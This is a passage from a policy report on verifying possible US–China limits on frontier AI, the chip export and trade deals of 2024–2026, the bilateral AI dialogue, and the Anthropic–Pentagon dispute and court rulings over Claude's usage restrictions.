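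Researchers have published methods for checking training by rerunning it, but others have found ways to fool some of these methods, and no treaty could rely on them yet. The reruns would also need a data centre that both governments trusted. Under one proposal, the inspectors would supply and secure the computers while the host guarded the room around them, so that only the verdict could leave the room.

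Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would record the data passing between chips. Some versions could work with existing chips, but the strongest would require new networking hardware, and precise monitoring might take millions of devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment of one type of secure add-on processor, estimating that engineers could design and test it in less than two years.

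### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret AI project needs many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. They suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, which would make it harder for an employer to suppress complaints. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and receive a reward for exposing a false one. Scher and colleagues would also use information from equipment vendors and the technicians who maintain cooling systems. They expect some of these people to come forward, because governments would probably sign a treaty limiting AI only if many people were already afraid of it.

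Insiders might not expose a secret AI project quickly. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, described it to the British. An engineer in China who reported a secret project to American inspectors would be taking an enormous risk. A government could also limit the project to a small group of people it trusted and watched, and that group could shrink as AI does more of the work.

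Whistleblower programmes and interviews already exist in other fields, so governments could adapt them to AI sooner than they could redesign chips. But nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to evade the limit.

### How much detection would be enough

A state that wanted to cheat would train where it was least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch forbidden training 90 percent of the time at a declared site but only 30 percent of the time at a hidden one. The state would use a hidden site, so inspections at declared sites would do little to stop it.

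In the earlier example of two equal states, a penalty of 2 deterred cheating only if the chance of detection was above one half. Three independent ways of finding hidden sites, each with a 30 percent chance of success, would together find a site about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). But the methods may not be independent. If a state could defeat all three by building on a closed military base, inspectors would gain little from using more than one.

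Inspectors would also have to find the cheating in time. If they visited once a month, they could arrive weeks after a site with 10,000 chips had finished a run of 10²⁴ operations.

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors can often make up for missing technology if they get more access. If so, part of what Sacks calls impossible could be done with access that neither government has been willing to allow. That reluctance may be as hard to overcome as the technical problems, since a government that opened its data centres today would have little protection for its secrets.

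### What would weaken these checks

Better training methods are the most serious long-term problem. If they keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Training it today would take 10,000 chips more than nine months. By then, the same chips would need about three days, and 100 chips in a container could do it in nine months. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent a given capability for ever. But it could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread.

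Developers can also divide training among many sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the computers synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes, so their traffic would be hard to recognise. Nobody knows whether this method can produce models that match the best. If it can, a state could spread 10,000 chips across 100 containers, none of which would attract attention. Supply records would still show that someone had bought the chips, unless the purchase predated the records.

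Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one state secretly held all of those and they were as fast as H100s, it could do 10²⁴ operations in about 42 minutes and 10²⁶ in about three days. Any one country probably has far fewer secret chips, but a treaty would need a thorough search for existing chips before either side could rely on it.

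A developer could also evade the limit by starting from an existing model. Further training after the main run, called post-training, can add new abilities and typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For DeepSeek-R1, 1 percent would be about 4 × 10²² operations, which 100 chips could do in 12 days. The developer could instead train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the limit. Inspectors who looked only at the smaller model's training run might find nothing wrong.

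Copied or published weights are even harder to check, because anyone who has them can run the model without training it. Inspectors could help prevent copying by confirming that weights never leave a guarded data centre. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so those methods would usually miss a small group running a copied model.

### Safety tests and military use

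A promise to test models before release would be easier to check than a ban on training, because inspectors would have to confirm that the developer ran the agreed tests on the model it released, rather than prove that no secret project existed. A developer could compute a short code, or hash, from the model's weights when it ran the tests and again after release. If anyone had changed the weights in between, the codes would differ.

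The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted part of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. They used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing sensitive information. However, existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

Even an honest test result may not show that a model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of testing is at an early stage, so a model could pass every agreed test and still be dangerous. A developer could also release a tested model to the public and secretly run another without safeguards. To rule that out, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips and undeclared work, just as they would under a ban on training.

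Military limits are especially hard to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict the use of weapons data in training, but they note that small models are often enough for narrow military purposes. A state could train one on a few chips in a secret base, and governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors inside. A rule that a human must approve each attack would be even harder to verify, because it concerns what officers do in a crisis. Inspectors could watch a demonstration, but the army could change its procedures afterwards.

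Governments sometimes make promises that can't be verified. In a May 2026 interview, Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, Sacks himself cited as a success the 2024 understanding between Washington and Beijing to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. Neither side can verify it, but each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each may keep the promise anyway. A pause in training is different, because each side would gain by breaking it in secret.

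## What Washington and Beijing traded, 2024 to 2026

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a limit on frontier AI, so they have not had to work out how to check one. Between 2024 and 2026 they made deals about chips and held talks about AI safety, sometimes in the same meetings. As far as an outsider can tell, neither government made concessions on chips in return for a safety commitment. Washington sold chip access for money and eased an export rule for the sake of a trade truce, while the safety talks produced promises that required very little of either side.

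### Chips for revenue

Nvidia made the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, weak enough to comply with American export rules. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales of such chips to China, provided they gave the US Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump first asked for 20 percent and agreed to 15 after negotiating with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

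China promised nothing in this deal. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of chips, the Treasury would collect $1.5 billion whether or not Chinese labs tested their models for dangerous capabilities. The revenue share also made chips a weaker bargaining tool, because the US government would give up revenue whenever it refused a licence.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell China better chips, including Nvidia's H200, in return for a 25 percent share for the US government. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed selling either chip (*Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Trump said he had discussed the matter with Xi, but Phillips-Robins saw no sign that China had given anything in return (*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, 2025). In January 2026, the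 Commerce Department, which issues export licences, began reviewing applications to sell advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

### Minerals for an export rule

Six weeks before he announced the H200 sales, Trump had made a more conventional trade with Xi. China had answered American tariffs by restricting its exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the two presidents agreed on a truce. For a year, China would suspend its newest rare-earth controls and the United States would suspend a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list.

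The American rule was a security measure, so Washington did make a national-security concession in Busan, but it got minerals in return. The exchange was easier to monitor and enforce than a deal about AI training would be, because importers notice quickly when shipments stop and each government could bring back its own restriction soon after the other broke the truce. Even so, China delivered less than Washington wanted. In September 2026, the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

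Phillips-Robins found it baffling that Trump had won the truce without offering chips and then conceded them anyway. Because the concession came after China had agreed to the truce, it couldn't have secured that agreement. Phillips-Robins mentions that Trump may have wanted better relations with China in general, but in that case Beijing was free to decide whether to give anything in return.

### Critics and defenders of the sales

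Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was handing away its advantage. FDD warned that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, which were already building AI into autonomous weapons, partly with American components. It also said the sale set a bad precedent for later negotiations, which seems right, since a country that gets better chips without making a promise has less reason to make one in exchange for the next generation of chips.

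The administration argued that Nvidia would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers, leaving them with less revenue and experience to improve their products. Phillips-Robins doubted this because Beijing had set out to build its own chip industry long before the American controls, and had signalled that it would make companies keep buying from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Bauerle Danzman accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether controls slow China down or just give its chipmakers a captive market, but she complains that the administration was "auctioning access to the highest bidder" instead of engaging in that debate.

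The harm the sales could do depended mostly on how many chips China bought. The H200 was only about 30 percent more powerful than Huawei's best chip in late 2025, so on raw performance a Chinese lab could replace 1,000 H200s with about 1,300 Huawei chips. But China could not make enough Huawei chips. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American firms would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

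The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that without limits China would buy more than two million H200s in a year. The American advantage in installed computing power would then shrink from more than 10:1 to between 5:1 and 1.2:1. Sales in the low hundreds of thousands would matter much less, partly because many of those chips would replace ones that Chinese firms already smuggled in or used remotely.

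Phillips-Robins therefore recommended selling the chips slowly. The Commerce Department can limit the number of chips in a licence, set an expiry date, attach conditions and revoke the licence later. It could, for example, hold back each batch until China made progress on rare-earth shipments or trade. The administration had already done something similar in the Gulf. In May 2025, Trump announced partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that would involve millions of chips. Six months later, the department had approved only 35,000, reportedly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was waiting for the Emiratis to make the investments they had promised.

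Washington could attach safety conditions to chip licenses, which would allow the kind of step-by-step exchange that was so hard to arrange in 1946. For example, the department might release 20,000 chips each time a group of Chinese labs completed an agreed set of tests. It has demanded security conditions for chips before. Under Biden, an Emirati technology firm had to give up its Huawei hardware and accept strict safeguards to get advanced chips. In 2025, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff brokered an agreement to lift those restrictions.

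The sales may also have made the remaining controls harder to maintain. For years the United States had pressed Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for shared security. Nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers, and Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch would keep restricting those sales while Washington took a share of Nvidia's revenue. The agreements O'Keefe and Belfield proposed would depend on the same allies.

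### Few orders, then a tighter rule

Within days of Trump's announcement, Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing the Chinese government for permission to import the H200. But the government reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes, and the Ministry of State Security considered making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs.

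Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave no figures and had reason to play down a sale that many in Washington disliked, but his account fits what Beijing had been expected to do.

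If Bessent is right that China is not buying the chips, they can't have strengthened its army, as the critics predicted, or taken customers from Huawei, as the defenders predicted.

The H200 will also be a weaker offer in a few years. Huawei expects to match the H200's performance in late 2027, about three and a half years after Nvidia released it. Nvidia will probably still make far more chips than Huawei, so a large quantity of H200s would stay attractive longer than a small one. But to get the same promise from China in 2028, Washington might have to offer the newer Blackwell chips it now withholds, and so give up more of its lead.

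Chinese companies could also get computing power without a licence. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027, data centres rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and on overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. Press reports linking Huang to a suspected Chinese agent, which Beijing called a smear, had also strengthened those who wanted tighter controls.

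China's Commerce Ministry said the new restrictions violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures. Beijing evidently regards American restraint on chip rules as part of the truce, even though the truce had not given it any chips. China's suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, was about to expire, so Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse.

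On 24 November, China extended the suspension instead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient but still had "many options". The Straits Times suggests Xi wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027 and is waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces its rules. Strict enforcement could make licensed chips more valuable to China, since its companies would have fewer ways around the controls, but it could also push those companies towards Huawei's chips.

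### From Geneva to the September summit

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes both delegations as generalists who lacked the technical expertise to discuss frontier models. Singer, by contrast, says the Americans brought technical experts and only the Chinese did not. The talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

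In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both made the same promise, and neither had to make a separate concession in return. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the statement as a foundation for further agreements. In one essay, Sun Chenghao suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so governments would have to go through the steps of a nuclear decision and agree on where AI was too dangerous to use.

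Under Trump, official contact on AI resumed slowly. After the Busan meeting, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new government dialogue. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not yet issued its own statement when Asia Society published its analysis.

The United States and China held the first meeting of the new dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue, so the same officials were discussing both tariffs and the dangers of AI.

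This arrangement gives the safety talks the attention of powerful people, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt the talks, as Thorbecke warned. It also puts the US Treasury, which has little experience with AI, in charge of them. Asia Society calls the underlying difficulty an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models but has no power to stop a release. The security agencies have more authority, but testing models is not their main work. China has no agency with clear power to evaluate frontier models either. If Bessent promised He that the United States would delay a dangerous model, it is unclear which agency would carry out the promise.

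Later in September, Trump received Xi in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue by November. They also extended the trade truce by two months, and the White House said China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Neither government said the AI measures depended on the trade measures.

The AI measures were also much less specific. The coal purchase had a quantity and a date, while the two governments had still not settled when to use the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

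### Two accounts of the Shenzhen agreement

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They talked for about an hour and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI.

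Bessent described this agreement in more than one way, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an officer ordered an attack by 500 drones that then chose their own targets, a rule about launching operations would allow it because a human gave the order, but a rule about every military decision would forbid it because the drones decided what to hit.

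China described the talks more cautiously. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's Foreign Ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

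| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, May 2026 | No separate statement at first | A formal result of the summit |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | About "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had accepted | About "AI" |
| Human control, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military action | AI stays under human control, with no mention of military systems |

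The disagreement over the name mostly reflects Trump's taste, since he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The difference over Shenzhen is more serious, because China could comply fully with its own statement and still let a weapon choose its targets, as long as it considered the weapon to be under human control.

Even a clear rule might not change much in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. He thinks that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. Officers could remain involved by approving each recommendation, but if they do so within two seconds, they are hardly deciding anything.

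The Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima statement but is much vaguer. In Lima, both presidents affirmed a principle about one kind of decision. Sun had suggested extending human control to other strategic weapons, but wanted experts from both countries to work on the definitions first. In Shenzhen, the presidents apparently agreed to the extension without defining the terms. As in Lima, neither side made a concession in exchange for the other's promise, and Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

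### How far ahead is the United States?

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He also refused to share American work on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the United States led by at least a year or a year and a half, and that some people thought it was two years. Other estimates vary widely.

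| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | AI in general | One to two years |
| ChinaTalk | AI models | Six to seven months |
| Bessent, November 2026 | AI chips | Probably "many years" |
| Institute for Progress, in Phillips-Robins | Installed computing power in late 2025 | More than 10 to 1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. On these figures, the United States has a very large lead in hardware and a much smaller one in the models built with it. That fits ChinaTalk's account of Chinese labs as close followers. Trump did not explain how he arrived at his figure.

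Trump's figure also supports slowing down more strongly than he seems to think. A country with an 18-month lead could pause for six months and still be a year ahead, while a country with a six-month lead could lose all of it. If he is right, the United States could be more cautious than ChinaTalk's estimate would allow. Sacks's objection that Washington could not verify a Chinese pause would also matter less, because the United States would have more time to notice any cheating.

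Trump's refusal to open American AI work to inspection makes more sense if the American lead is large, because China would then have more to learn from inspections. The refusal also rules out most agreements in which each side checks the other's data centres. A deal could still rely on satellites and supply records, which reveal less.

### What each government said it wanted

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it.

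Bessent has been more willing to discuss safety, though he also wants American labs to stay ahead. He told CNBC that their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He adds that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Sharing testing methods could make both countries' models safer, but it would not limit what either country builds.

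China's public position sounds more cooperative but does not include a slowdown either. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue the dialogue but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's opposition to global rules leaves little room for a larger UN role. The day before he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

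Chinese scholars also object to how Washington connects AI with national security. Xiao Qian, who contributed to the Tsinghua collection, argues that treating too much technology as a security matter deepens mistrust and makes cooperation on safety politically difficult when it is most needed. She wants Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI. This appeals to Beijing because Washington justifies its export controls on national-security grounds. But China also restricts minerals with military uses, and its armed forces are adopting AI, so American officials have some grounds for treating AI as a security matter.

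### The November talks and the Miami meeting

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November 2026, according to UDN. Bessent had confirmed on 10 November that preparations had begun. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have published results.

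In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's exchange of testing practice would be a reasonable first step. Asia Society expects the whole process to take at least a year or two. It thinks biological, nuclear and chemical weapons may be the easiest subjects to start with, since neither country wants AI to help others build them. Cybersecurity is more awkward, because American officials accuse China of hacking critical infrastructure and Chinese firms of training their models on the outputs of American models.

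Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was cutting back the G20's agenda and treating the summit mainly as a setting for their meeting.

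Trade was the main business they had left for Miami. They still had to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and decide what to do about the truce, which would expire on 10 January 2027. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on a German website for investors, listed AI regulation and Taiwan as other expected topics. It also listed the Chinese measures that could return if the truce lapsed, including the rare-earth controls, an extra 24 percent tariff on American goods, port fees and sanctions on American companies.

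Beijing was also expanding its export controls. At the end of November, it announced that from 29 December exporters would need permission to sell certain walking robots, their main components and related software abroad. Reuters reported that limits on selected AI products would follow.

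## The bargain between AI developers and the US government

Any limit on AI that Trump promised Xi would have little effect unless American companies followed it. The companies own the models, while the government controls much of what they need to build better ones, so the two have plenty to trade. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, described such a trade in late 2025. Buchanan also advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

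### What each side would supply

Buchanan and Collins want the government to start with electricity. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The companies can pay for it, but they need permits from federal, state and local authorities. The country added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020. The government also decides which foreign researchers can enter the country, and about 70 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States between 2010 and 2021 came from abroad. It could also help companies protect model weights from foreign spies by sharing intelligence about hacking attempts and helping to vet staff.

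In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy frontier models and learn to use them. They would also work with officials to keep AI from undermining democracy.

Safety is a fairly small part of this bargain. Buchanan and Collins want companies to keep letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, and want the tests to be more rigorous. The centre has already worked with Anthropic and the Department of Energy to check whether models have dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. But the testing would stay voluntary, and a company that stopped taking part would not lose electricity or visas under the proposal. The government would consider sweeping regulation only if AI became so dangerous that a single user could cause a catastrophe.

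By their account, Washington was not delivering its side of the bargain. In September 2025, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which many skilled immigrants use. It had also cut back support for new power lines and lost many of the technical experts who would have to carry out such a bargain.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, had proposed a partnership with a different purpose, in which governments and AI companies would study what hostile states and criminals could do with the most advanced models, and whether people could lose control of one, and then prepare defences. They set aside how the US military should use AI. Governments would need the companies because no public institution is likely to match their money, staff and knowledge.

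The work would take up the companies' scarce engineers and computing time. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that governments offer long-term contracts, quick permits for a few urgent projects, access to government data and protection for data centres. They also suggest a "safe harbour" from lawsuits, which would give developers some protection if they followed published testing standards and their model later caused harm. A developer that released a model despite evidence of catastrophic risk could still face ruinous claims.

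Safety is a much larger part of this partnership, and the safe harbour makes it a real exchange because developers would get legal protection only if they did the tests. Courts could enforce this exchange without waiting for an official to act. Companies would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models, would normally not publish a frontier model's weights before that evaluation, and could not use government support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

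Zelikow and colleagues advise governments against relying on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", but they point out that the president can coerce companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence. In their reading, he could use it to make companies take part or to claim chips from firms such as Nvidia. Fourteen months later, the Secretary of War threatened to use the Act against an AI company.

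### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic had already done much of what Buchanan and Collins ask. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei writes that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

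The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the uncontested facts of the dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

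In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, so surveillance could be legal and still go much further than Congress had expected. The Pentagon answered that the armed forces should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

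In grand-bargain terms, Anthropic was making a national-security concession and asking the government for a safety commitment in return. Even if the Pentagon had agreed, the commitment would have been weak, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

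These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Anthropic still refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter that followed on 4 March was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the letter covered only customers who used Claude directly in work for the Pentagon.

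### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement statute, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude |
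| Practical effect | Blocks the wider sanctions, including the ban on unrelated business | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence "slim". The whole justification was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, but backed away from this claim during the case. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of its right to free speech. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after announcing the sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of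 sabotage.

Her ruling did not give Anthropic its contract back. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for offering them.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the label while the case went on, saying it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But it held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains restrictions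 into Claude, and the majority thought this gave the Pentagon enough reason to worry that the model would refuse a military task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad legal significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will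 probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

The Pentagon still defends the label. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits the talks failed over, and he may have had older terms in mind. Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical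 AI keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is valid, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know beforehand what it will refuse to do.

This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poor reason to stop a company that makes uniforms from using Claude in its accounts department. The Washington ruling is also awkward for AI safety in general, because developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse dangerous requests. If a trained refusal can make a developer a supply chain risk, any developer could lose its military business because of its safety training, and the Pentagon would decide when that happened.

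### When one company refuses

Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows why a single developer has limited power to set terms. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude at 10 without restrictions and 8 with them, and a rival's model at 9 without restrictions and 7 with them. If only Anthropic insists on restrictions, the Pentagon buys the rival's unrestricted model, worth 9. Anthropic loses the contract, and the military can still do what Anthropic hoped to prevent. If the rival also insists on restrictions, the Pentagon's best option is Claude with restrictions, worth 8, so the restrictions stay in place.

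The example also suggests why a government might punish a company it no longer needs. If punishing Anthropic deters the rival from asking for the same restrictions, the Pentagon keeps a model worth 9 instead of settling for one worth 8. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic made a similar point to the appeals court, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

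Anthropic has survived the sanctions. In March, it told the court that cancelled contracts could total hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In November, it went public at $83 a share, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at almost $2 trillion. They fell back towards $83 the next day, when Michael repeated the accusation on television. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to win in California. Contractors also have to be careful in the meantime. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to put companies that use Claude in federal work at legal risk.

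The government still wanted the technology. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Anthropic's bug-finding model Mythos a "separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The government used the company's technology but fought the only two limits the company attached, which supports the objection that a state in this kind of bargain will want capability more than safety.

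### Export controls as a licence to release

The government also controls models it does not buy. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington now runs a de facto licensing system for AI models. Officials use export controls to decide whether a company may release a model to the public, only to approved users, or not at all. One reason was the suspicion that people in China could use American models to attack US critical infrastructure.

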